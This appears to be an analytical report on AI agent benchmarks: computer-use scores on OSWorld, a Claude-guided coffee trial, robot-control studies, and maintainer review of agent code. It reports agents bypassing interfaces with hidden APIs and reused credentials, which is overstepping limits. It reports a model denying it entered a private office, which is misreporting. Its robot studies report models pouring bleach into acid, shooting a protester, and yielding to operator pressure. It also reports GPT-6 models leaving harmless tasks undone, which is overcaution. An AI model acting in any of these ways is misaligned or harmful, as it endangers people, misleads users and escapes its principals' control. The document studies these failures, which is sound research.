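The formula fits the published scores well. Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in 318 steps on average, which implies an unrepaired error in about 0.6% of steps. At that rate, an agent would complete 83% of 30-step tasks, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that frontier agents score 79 to 83% on the original benchmark. The greater length of the tasks could therefore account for most of the fall in scores by itself.

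The calculation shows that an agent could get more than 99% of its steps right and still score low on a long workflow. The match is not proof, though, because errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, many of an agent's steps don't affect the result, and the newer tasks also demand different skills.

### Changing only the input or the tools

Testing the same model with different kinds of screen input helps separate poor vision from poor planning. Besides screenshots, Xie and colleagues gave some agents the screen's accessibility tree. This text list included each item's position and size, so a model could work out coordinates without estimating them from the screenshot.

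| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and text list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 5.4% | 5.1% |

The text roughly doubled three models' scores but slightly lowered Gemini Pro 1.5's. Even with exact positions, no model in the table completed more than one task in eight. Poor vision clearly limited agents in 2024, but it probably wasn't the only problem.

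Agents can become much less reliable when the screen is rearranged or cluttered. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which their agents succeeded about half the time, then moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. These changes cut performance by 60 to 80%. The user's goal was the same, so the agents must have relied heavily on a familiar layout. Poor planning also caused some of the loss, because agents often failed to enlarge a window that had become too small.

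*OSWorld 2.0* compares agents that performed one action per screenshot with agents that could perform several. With several actions allowed, Opus 4.8 looked at the screen about half as often, and its completion rate rose from 18.5% to 20.6%. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%. These gains amount to only a few tasks and could be due to chance. Still, if agents failed mainly because they saw the screen too rarely, halving the number of screenshots should have lowered the completion rate.

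Yang and colleagues' main agent, based on Opus 4.8, works through code and delegates screen work to a specialist model. They replaced Opus with a much smaller model as the specialist and changed nothing else. The partial score barely fell on the repaired version of the original OSWorld, from 81.9% to 81.1%, but on OSWorld 2.0 it fell from 61.6% to 43.2%.

Skill at using the screen therefore appears to matter a good deal on long tasks, even when an agent does most of its work in code. But the size of the drop is hard to explain, because the original system used its specialist on only 28 of the 108 tasks. Scores on those tasks would have to fall by an average of 71 percentage points to account for the drop. The new specialist may have affected more tasks, or random variation may have contributed.

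### Working around the screen with code

However, agents can often use code instead of the screen, as on many of the original OSWorld tasks. Code can also read things that a screenshot may not show, such as the formula in a spreadsheet cell. Many programs offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send them commands. *ASIL* (2026) argues for replacing screenshots and clicks with structured information of this kind, and cites earlier systems that became more efficient by using APIs.

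Yang and colleagues tested the idea on OSWorld 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.8:

| Set-up | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screenshot-based agent | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| Main agent operates the screen itself, without the specialist | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Code, with a separate specialist for the screen | 26.9% | 61.6% |

The best set-up also cost about $7.80 per task instead of $72. But an agent with only the command line did worse than the standard screenshot-based agent, so code alone could not replace the screen. The command-line agent also lacked the full system's separate checker and helper agents, which probably explains part of its low score.

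Code didn't remove most failures either. Yang and colleagues examined the 79 tasks that their best system didn't complete perfectly. They attributed 38 to wrong values or misread instructions. In another 14, the checker had wrongly accepted faulty work, such as a file in the wrong place. A further 22 involved ambiguous instructions, or audio, video and real-time interaction that the model couldn't handle, and five remained unclassified. The system rarely looks at the screen, yet it completed only 27% of the tasks, which suggests that poor vision isn't the main obstacle.

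Code works best for documents, spreadsheets, calendars and other software that stores its data in accessible files or databases. It helps little when an agent has to drag an object across a canvas, close a dialog box that accepts no scripted commands or read a value that exists only on the screen. It also can't determine whether a chart or an edited photograph looks right. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) notes that operating the graphical interface is the only workable option when a program has no stable API. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses screenshots rather than text lists of the screen's contents in its main tests, because such lists vary between programs and are sometimes incomplete or missing.

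Even when an agent can reach the data through code, it may produce the wrong kind of result. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. In a presentation task, it supplied pictures of an animation when the user needed editable objects.

An agent that bypasses the interface can also bypass rules that a company has built into it. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs. In some of these runs, the agents used hidden APIs or reused login credentials, and in others they changed system settings or forced programs to close. An employer might welcome a script that fills in a spreadsheet but forbid one that uses an employee's login to submit a payment without the usual confirmation screen.

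## One trial in which Claude guided a person making coffee

Agents that have trouble with a screen can often switch to code, but they can't use code to find out what is in someone's kitchen cupboards. The best-known test of whether AI can cope with an unfamiliar home is to have it make coffee there, an idea that goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes an interview from that year in which Wozniak predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He thought making coffee drew on 10 or 20 years of human learning, and listed steps such as "going down the wrong way, going back, finding the kitchen".

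Wozniak was only making a prediction. A participant suggested the "Wozniak Test" in October 2009, at a workshop in Tennessee on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad range of abilities that people have. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* is that participant's account, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the test's rules. A robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose owner has no connection with the researchers. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask the owner questions, but nobody may help it physically.

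Adams and colleagues thought a 10-year-old could pass the test in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different homes. They argued that the hard part for a robot would be using many skills together when nobody had defined the task in advance, so that it "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". They also thought cheating would be hard, because kitchens and coffee-making equipment vary too much for anyone to program every movement beforehand.

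### The trial in a London flat

In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI, tried this test without a robot. The contributor, Phil, had seen a remark on Reddit that robots still couldn't go into a new house and make a coffee, and wondered whether a language model could do it if a person carried out its instructions. Phil used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was free and already on Phil's phone. Phil would send photographs, follow basic directions such as going through a door or pushing a button, and ask for clarification of anything more advanced.

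Claude first asked which way the kitchen was, and Phil told it to work that out. It then chose a doorway and reported seeing a washing machine or some other white appliance through it. Phil thinks this was a lab coat hanging on a door, but one commenter argued that Claude had meant a different doorway and had correctly spotted part of the fridge. Claude's instructions led Phil to the living room, which Claude mistook for a bedroom, and then to two more wrong rooms. Claude found the kitchen only after Phil interpreted a confusing instruction generously and took a photo from a little further down the hall.

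Claude went on misidentifying things in the kitchen:

| What Claude reported | What was there | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| An electric kettle by the dish rack | A saucepan | Claude recognised it days later, when shown it on its own |
| A French press | A blue Thermos mug | Nothing depended on it |
| A jar of instant coffee | Cocoa powder, next to the real coffee | Claude asked for a closer photograph and corrected itself |
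| Steam, perhaps from a kettle | Glare from the sun | The helper explained |
| The pan on the back right burner | The pan on the front right burner | The helper lit the back burner, then moved the pan |
| Milk bottles | Something else, possibly salt | The trial ended |

Claude also did some things well. It read the brand name on the right jar and recognized it as a coffee brand. When Phil turned the knob on the stove and said he could hear gas but saw no flame, Claude immediately told him to turn it off. It then wrongly concluded that the stove had to be lit by hand, although it had an ignition button. Phil happened to have a lighter in a kitchen drawer, so the attempt could continue.

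The trial produced a cup of black instant coffee, which Phil didn't enjoy. It was "a perfectly okay mug of coffee" with the usual additions, which Claude had not helped to find.

### Working only with what was in view

According to Phil, Claude made no mistakes about objects that were the main subject of a photograph, but it had trouble with things at the edge of a crowded picture.

Phil was more interested in a different weakness. Claude kept trying to solve each problem with things it had already seen and rarely looked for anything else. While searching for the kitchen, it went back to doors from earlier photographs before looking for new ones. When it couldn't find a kettle, it settled for the saucepan. The flat's kettle was on a stretch of counter that none of the photographs showed, and Claude never asked for a few wide shots of the room.

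A person can look around with almost no effort. Phil had walked past the kitchen door early in the search and would have noticed it without turning to look. Claude had to give an instruction and wait for a photograph each time it wanted to see something new. That gave it a reason to look less often, but doing so was a mistake, since two or three wide shots would have taken less time than the search for a kettle did. A failure to explore is easy to miss in a terminal, where one short command lists every file in a directory.

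A commenter on Phil's post compared Claude to a guide with poor eyesight, and thought such a guide should notice its own mistakes and ask for photographs from more angles. Claude did this once, with the cocoa, but not at the stove, where it said the water was heating while the pan stood on an unlit burner.

### Where the two-minute estimate comes from

Another commenter, who appears to work at METR, used the trial to make what they called a very noisy estimate of Claude's time horizon for making coffee. They counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without human help: failing to find its way between rooms, confusing the two burners, and mistaking something else for milk. They guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee with milk and sugar in an unfamiliar house.

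Three errors in seven minutes is one every 2.3 minutes. If such errors strike at a constant rate λ, the chance of getting through t minutes without one is

p = exp(−λt), with λ = 3/7 ≈ 0.43 per minute.

Setting p to one half gives the 50% horizon:

h = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 × 2.33 ≈ 1.6 minutes.

The commenter gave a 95% confidence interval of 33 seconds to 8 minutes, and credited it to Claude. The standard method for counts of rare events confirms it. Three observed errors are consistent with a true average between 0.62 and 8.8 per attempt, and the formula converts those averages to horizons of 7.8 minutes and 33 seconds. The commenter also calculated that a model with a 20-minute horizon would have a 0.2% chance of making three such errors in seven minutes.

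METR's January 2026 note rounds the result to "only ~2 minutes" and gives no interval. The result appears directly below the 40 to 100 times figure for computer use, and the two seem to agree, since the simplified OSWorld calculation gave 1.8 minutes. The close match is mostly luck, because the coffee figure comes from one attempt and its interval covers a 14-fold range, while the OSWorld figure comes from hundreds of tasks.

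### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

The interval allows only for chance variation in the number of errors. It takes for granted that three was the right count, and the commenter decided which mistakes counted after reading the whole transcript. They weren't sure about the milk, since Claude might have corrected itself if it had seen a photograph of the bottles. A stricter judge could add the ignition button, because without a lighter in the kitchen the attempt might have stopped there. The same formula gives:

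| Unrecoverable errors counted | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 minutes | 40 seconds to 20 minutes |
| 3 | 1.6 minutes | 33 seconds to 8 minutes |
| 4 | 1.2 minutes | 28 seconds to 4.5 minutes |

Leaving out the doubtful milk error doesn't change the central estimate much, but it raises the upper limit to 20 minutes, a length the commenter had thought the data ruled out.

A constant error rate also describes coffee-making poorly. Several of the seven minutes are spent waiting for water to boil, when little can go wrong, while finding the kitchen and lighting the stove are each risky and happen only once. The assumption also affects predictions for longer tasks. A constant rate implies that Claude would get through a seven-minute attempt without a serious error about 5% of the time, whereas METR's usual curve, with the same 1.6-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, would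 predict 22%.

The seven minutes is a guess at how long the task would take a person who walks around the flat and uses their own eyes and hands. Under METR's usual rule that people and agents get the same materials, the comparison would be with a person elsewhere who sees only still photographs and replies in text. If that person needed 20 minutes, the same three errors would imply a horizon of 4.6 minutes.

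A human guide might make serious errors too. One commenter, who sometimes gives technical support for industrial equipment, described asking somebody to check that all the cables on an enclosure were connected properly. They took 20 minutes to discover that the network cable was missing, because the request hadn't said how many cables there should be. This commenter thought that a moderately skilled person would beat Claude at guiding someone to a coffee, but by less than people might expect. Another commenter offered to play either part in a trial with a human guide, and admitted that they wouldn't have recognised the coffee brand. Without such a trial, nobody can tell how much of the difficulty was due to Claude's own limitations and how much to seeing the flat through occasional photographs.

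Phil also admitted to being a lenient helper. Besides moving the pan, Phil told Claude that there was no kettle in the photographs, accepted a vague instruction to look for a teaspoon, and replaced one early reply that had revealed too much about the doors. Claude was also lucky that every cupboard, shelf or drawer Phil photographed contained what it was looking for. One commenter argued that a person standing in for a robot should give almost no benefit of the doubt and shouldn't even ask clarifying questions.

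The trial was harder than the Wozniak Test in one respect, though. Adams and colleagues let the robot ask the owner questions, and one of their example tasks is to follow directions to the kitchen. Their rules would have allowed Claude's opening question, and an answer might have prevented the first of the three errors.

In another respect the trial was far easier, because Phil did everything that needed hands. Claude never had to grip a jar, work the stiff catch on the lighter or pour boiling water from a saucepan. The estimate therefore covers only seeing and planning, and a robot that did the handling itself could have failed in many more ways. Phil guessed that a little extra training would make models much better at such guidance, and that with robot bodies they might soon do useful jobs around the home "most of the time", which might not be often enough.

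### Later attempts with other models

Several commenters objected that Sonnet 4.5 had weak vision for a leading model of its time, so its mistakes were weak evidence of what AI in general could do. One of them repeated the test at home with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, and reported no real mistakes or major inefficiencies. A reader of the transcript thought Gemini had mostly recognised objects better than they could have from the same pictures, apart from one confusion over a door in a mirror. However, this tester's home was smaller and tidier than Phil's. In an unfinished run, the same tester found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Gemini.

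Newer models have had mixed results. A tester who used GPT-5.5 had coffee in six minutes. The run had one plausible failure, when the model left out the instruction to open the kettle before turning on the tap and gave it only after the tester asked how to get the water in. The model also looked for cups in the wrong place after seeing the right cabinet, and never checked that the sugar container held sugar. The kitchen was next to the front door, so this run didn't test the search that Sonnet had struggled with.

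Another person tried Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 and reported that both failed badly. Their vision seemed much better than Sonnet's, but their reasoning didn't seem much better. One of them repeatedly told the tester to turn on an espresso machine by pressing a button that wasn't the power button. When the machine stayed off, the model suggested reporting the fault to the owner, who was the tester.

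If the tester reported it accurately, the one success with Gemini is enough to disprove any general claim that language models of that generation couldn't guide a willing person to a cup of coffee. Fable 5 failed despite passing 86% of the tasks on the repaired OSWorld, so a high score on short desktop tasks evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can find the switch on an espresso machine. Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0, yet GPT-5.5 did better at coffee. Differences between the kitchens may explain this reversal as easily as differences between the models, since an espresso machine has more controls to mix up than a kettle.

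We can't tell from these reports how often each model would succeed. A model with the error rate estimated for Sonnet 4.5 would have about a one-in-20 chance of completing a seven-minute run without error. If Sonnet and Gemini were equally prone to error, and their flats equally difficult, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three serious errors occurred in Sonnet's run. People may also be more likely to post about a triumph or a funny failure than about a middling result.

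One commenter proposed a "CoffeeBench" that would compare models properly. It would have to test every model in the same homes, define errors beforehand, and give human guides the same photographs. If a model made three serious errors per attempt and the errors were independent, about eight attempts would be enough to estimate its horizon to within a factor of 1.5 either way. Better models would need more attempts because they would make fewer errors to count.

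## Experiments with models that control robots

In the coffee trial, a person did the physical work and corrected some of Claude's mistakes. A robot will carry out a bad instruction just as it would a good one, so robot tests are a stricter check on whether a model can act in a physical space. Many of these tests also include hundreds of runs.

Robot makers often divide the work between two models. A language model decides what to do next, and a vision-language-action model (VLA), trained on robot data, turns each decision into movements. Some tests measure only how well a model chooses the next step, while others require a general model to control the movements too.

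### Butter-Bench

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only how well a model decides what a robot should do. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings. They used a wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms. The model gave simple commands, such as driving forward, rotating or going to a point on the map. It could also take photographs and exchange messages with people in the office.

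The job was to "pass the butter", after a joke in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Sharrock and colleagues split it into five parts, added the whole delivery as a sixth task, and ran each model five times on each. The table shows the three best models:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the exit and find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
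| Tell which package probably holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The three human operators steered the robot through a web page. They had the same tools as the models and did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

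The ranking of the models is uncertain because each had only 30 runs. Gemini succeeded in 12 runs and GPT-5 in nine. If the runs were independent, Gemini's true success rate could be from about 25% to 58%. The human average appears to be based on 18 attempts, one of which failed, but the gap between models and people is still far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the worst errors were spatial. On the four-metre task, the models kept choosing points on a straight line towards the kitchen, even when a wall was in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Opus 4.1's 60% score to luck, because its failed moves happened to carry the robot round a corner until the kitchen was in range. In another run, Opus suspected the right package and turned 45 degrees for a better look. It then decided it had turned too far, turned back 90 degrees and then another 90, said "I'm lost!" and gave up.

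The lowest scores had little to do with spatial reasoning, though. None of the models noticed that the user was missing. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and drove to its charger six seconds later. An agent could make the same mistake in an office chat, but a task suite that involves no people can't test for it.

Training for robot work didn't help here. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had adapted for reasoning about physical settings, averaged 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

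All of these models are now more than a year old, but researchers have run similar tests on newer ones. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published for Anthropic in July, models steered a simulated four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks, such as crossing a maze or returning to the start from memory. On a scale from 0 to 100, Opus 4.6 scored about 40 and Claude Mythos Preview 54. On a real robot dog, no model completed a single loop of the office corridors. They walked past openings, or continued as if they had turned into a corridor when they hadn't. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI released later, led the navigation comparisons on both success and route efficiency. These tests differ from Butter-Bench, so they don't show how many points a current model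 would gain on it.

Berman and colleagues also tried to find out what the models lacked. Coloured depth maps made little difference, but a compass reading improved navigation in every configuration they tested. For a robot arm, they added a cursor that the model could move around the picture to learn which object was under it and how far away that object was. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The newer models apparently recognise what is in a picture fairly well but have more trouble working out where they are in relation to it.

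### The same situation in words and in a room

A model that gets lost may also behave badly by accident. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. Each model faced the situations both as written hypotheticals and while controlling a simulated robot.

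The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and did much worse. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the numbers, such as Haiku handing a toddler a knife three times in ten, don't reflect real-world rates. The warning probably also applies to the gap between the text and robot versions, since the two differ most in situations that cause a robot to fail.

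The two main results may have different causes. A model can bring a toddler a knife because it misunderstands the scene and hasn't worked out what it is holding or who is in front of it. Misreading a floor plan could likewise explain why a robot enters the wrong room, but not why a model that knew where it had been then denied it. In some of the 62 runs, the model only suspected the truth. A flat denial in those runs is closer to overconfidence than to a lie, but it still misleads the user.

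In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) designed a test that makes the two kinds of failure easier to tell apart. Each of its eleven tasks combines a harmless-sounding request with a danger in the scene. In one, somebody in a kitchen needs the chopping board and asks the robot to move the knife, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Each task has six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. The clue to the danger is available in every version, but in some laboratory tasks a model that controls the robot step by step has to look up a container's record to see it.

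Across six models, the share of runs with a dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the rise:

| Model | Dangerous actions in chat | Dangerous actions with the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in all six versions, with no clear trend, and two GPT-6 models never went above 10%.

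In 73% of the dangerous runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. DeepSeek, for instance, reasoned that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas. It poured the bleach anyway and told the operator that the step was on the run sheet. DeepSeek understood the situation and had no harmful aim of its own, but it put the instruction first.

Misunderstanding still contributed to the dangerous runs. When models controlled the robot step by step, they never mentioned the hazard in 32% of these runs, compared with 3% when they gave a single answer. Some of the difference arose because the program that searched for such mentions had less text to search in the step-by-step runs. One task was to light a candle that had a curtain hanging a few centimetres above it. When asked about a picture of the scene, models chose to light the candle in 57 of 60 runs. When they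 controlled the robot from a text log that gave the curtain's height, they lit it in 14 of 60.

Alt found no measurable rise for Fable 5.2, whereas Bhamidipaty and colleagues found the Claude models much less safe with a robot. The two studies used different models and situations, and may also have differed in how much the models had to explore. Alt's tasks need little exploration, because the clue is either in what the model is shown or in a record it can look up. If that explains the different results, Claude's main difficulty is finding out what is around it, while the other three models fail to act on what they know.

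However, Fable 5.2 was easily persuaded to take dangerous actions. In 220 runs with step-by-step control, it took the dangerous action twice on the original request and 54 more times after the operator insisted. Reassurance that added no new information was often enough to persuade it. The GPT-6 models never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks undone.

In another simulation, described in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models only to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance and then carried on with the delivery. Poor vision is unlikely to explain the shootings. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so a language model that controls a robot won't inevitably behave this way.

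A robot can also seem well behaved because it is clumsy. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, describes RoboHarm, in which a group called Robocurve asked three models to do five hazardous tasks with real robot arms, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of its 100 trials, Fable 5.1 completed 34, and MolmoAct2, a specialised VLA, completed six. MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words, and it mostly fumbled the tasks. Fable refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but none of the other 80, which involved heat, electricity, batteries and chemicals. If models like these become more dexterous and nothing else changes, they will complete more of the harmful tasks.

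### General models against specialised robot models

Models that control robots are quickly becoming more dexterous. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, with no robot-specific training, on all 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, with 50 attempts at each task. Astra used three camera images to choose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles.

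It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on average, more than any of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.3%. GPT-5.5, an earlier general model, succeeded in only 0.9% with the same software, so the progress came from the model rather than the interface.

The lead over DM0.5 depends heavily on one kind of task:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
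|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

DM0.5 is ahead in three of the five categories. Without the open-ended tasks, its average would be 23.7% and Astra's 20.4%. The gaps are larger on individual tasks. Astra stacked blocks according to a verbal description in 40% of attempts, while no specialised model exceeded 3%. On building a tower, Astra reached 2% and the best specialised model 79%. In one attempt, Astra knocked over what it had built while reaching for the next block.

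Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra a description of each task and its scoring stages, taken from the benchmark's wiki, along with general advice such as using an idle arm's camera to look around. Nobody reran the specialised models with this text, so the inputs were not equal, though some of those models might not have been able to use it.

Results are similar on other simulated tests. On RoboLab, a set of 120 tasks, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports scores of 57.1% for Astra and 42.9% for the strongest specialised model. Astra scored 69.2% with ten times the budget. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of computation, and Astra is presumably much larger than the specialised model, which has seven billion parameters.

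In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Astra scored 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, another benchmark. The researchers' software let Astra check with the simulator whether it had finished, which wouldn't be possible in a real kitchen. They also wrote new tasks that are simple to understand but need exact alignment and well-coordinated turning movements, and Astra completed 11.1% of them.

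In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Astra succeeded 40% of the time on a real robot with no demonstrations to copy. It reliably picked things up and put them down, but it failed some of the more constrained tasks every time. It also chose unsafe grips and took a long time to think. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, so the drop from 76% in simulation to 40% on the real robot doesn't measure what a simulator leaves out.

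A robot can use a language model and a VLA together, but combining them well is hard. Berman and colleagues let language models supervise a VLA on simulated kitchen tasks by accepting, altering or replacing each movement it proposed. This worked far better than having the language models control the arm directly, which succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, but every combination did worse than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview too often overrode the VLA when the VLA would have succeeded. The strongest language models did help on three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all on its own.

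In September, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra* found that combined systems did better overall than Astra alone in several studies of manipulation. *VICTR* (2026), which includes a small pilot with Astra on robot arms, describes it as a capable planner but specialised models as still better at physical execution. General models now do better than specialised ones when the main difficulty is working out what the user wants, but still do worse when it is moving a hand accurately.

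In two other results from 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure tried its Helix 2.5 system in 30 unfamiliar homes, and Apple's HALO scored 91% in unseen interiors. How well such results predict a robot's performance in an ordinary home depends on who picked the homes and tasks, and on how often staff stepped in.

### Why physical work is hard to benchmark

METR tests a new model with around a thousand runs, many of which a computer can do at once. A robot does one run at a time, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. At 15 minutes per run, a thousand runs would take 250 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 40% and a 50% success rate, a test needs nearly 400 runs of each model, while Butter-Bench had 30 per model. Berman and colleagues say they could not run many real trials because they had to run them one at a time, so they report those trials as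 anecdotes and take their statistics from simulation.

Mistakes also do more harm than on a virtual machine, which can be restored from a saved copy. Zhang and colleagues' real robots damaged equipment. During the Butter-Bench tests, a model trying to warn people about some stairs drove closer to photograph them and went over the edge. In one of Berman and colleagues' runs, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and sent the robot dog charging at the glass until someone stopped it. Stopping the robot was sensible, but it means that the tester decides when a run has failed, and nobody learns whether the model would have corrected itself.

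Robots can also have faults unrelated to the model's skill. A charging dock broke while Andon Labs was developing Butter-Bench, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pages of mock-theatrical panic as the robot's battery ran down. Simulated robots have limits too. In *SayDo*, when models left harmless tasks unfinished under step-by-step control, 37% of the cases came after a failed command, partly because the arm couldn't reach. A score for excessive caution therefore includes some runs that failed because of the robot.

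Simulation avoids breakages and allows thousands of runs, but it is less realistic. Alt notes that simulated liquids, glass and fabric differ a good deal from real ones. Timing can be unrealistic too: in their direct-control tests, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models generated their responses. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could give only one every few seconds.

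A robotics score also depends on how the model is connected to the robot. The cursor raised Mythos Preview from 6% to 32% without changing the model. Shared test software would at least make such choices the same for everyone. *Inspect Robots* (2026) provides such a package and demonstrates it on a real two-armed robot, where people judge the record of each trial. The choice of software made little difference when Alt tested DeepSeek on an early version of *SayDo*. In the simulator, Alt counted 35 dangerous runs with this package and 38 with a home-made one.

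A time horizon for robots would also need human times, and it isn't obvious whether to time people doing the task by hand or steering the robot. People can put a cup on a shelf by hand in seconds but may need minutes with a remote-controlled gripper. The Butter-Bench operators were slower than the models on every task, which Sharrock and colleagues expected because they had designed the controls for language models. If steering a robot takes ten times as long as doing the job by hand, timing the operators would make the same robot's horizon ten times as long. Self-driving, the one physical entry in METR's 2025 comparison, largely avoids this problem because the person and the system drive the same car.

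## Expert review of work that passes automated tests

Moving an agent from a terminal to a screen or a robot changes its input, its tools and often how long the tasks take people, so it is hard to tell which change lowered the score. The effect of automated scoring is easier to isolate, because researchers can keep the task and the agent's work the same and change only how the work is judged. They can run a project's tests on code that an agent has already written, then ask an expert whether the code is good enough to use.

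Open-source software suits this method because its projects already have such experts. Anyone who wants to change a project submits proposed edits, and a maintainer reads them before deciding whether to merge them into the main code. Maintainers often ask for corrections to things that no test covers.

### Eighteen tasks from two projects

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early comparison of this kind. The researchers took 15 tasks from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks with a basic scaffold and couldn't see the human developers' tests.

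The agent passed the automated tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, excluding runs in which it had found the human solution on GitHub. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but none of the 15 could be merged as it was.

One task shows how code can work and still need editing. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. A family emoji, for example, counts as one character even though it consists of several codes. The agent's function counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and checks whether the total is zero, which it can never be. No test would detect this useless check because it never affects the result, but a reviewer would probably want it removed.

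METR sorted the faults into five types:

| Fault | In the 4 changes that passed the tests | In the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

Apart from faults in the main function, the problems were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed, so passing was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work. In one of the four, the reviewers also found a fault in the main function that the tests had missed.

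Four changes is a tiny sample, though. Even if half of all test-passing changes could be merged, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four could be.

A change that isn't mergeable can still be quite useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the tasks had taken the maintainers. These estimates are rough, because METR staff made them by comparing the agent's work with the human solution, without input from the original developers.

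These tasks don't seem to have been harder than the ones in METR's own suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on that suite, and METR's curve with a typical slope of 0.6 would predict a 44% success rate on tasks of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the automated tests on 38% of these tasks, which is well within the margin of error. It fell short of its rating only when someone read its code.

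### What the maintainers rejected

In March, METR (2026) published a much larger comparison, with real maintainers as reviewers. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A program scores each solution using tests written for the original human fix. Four maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the problems. Most were small jobs, and the human solutions altered about 17 lines on average.

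The maintainers had to accept each change or request corrections, as they would in ordinary work. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. METR also told them not to object to missing tests, the most common fault found in the earlier study, because nobody had properly instructed the agents to write any.

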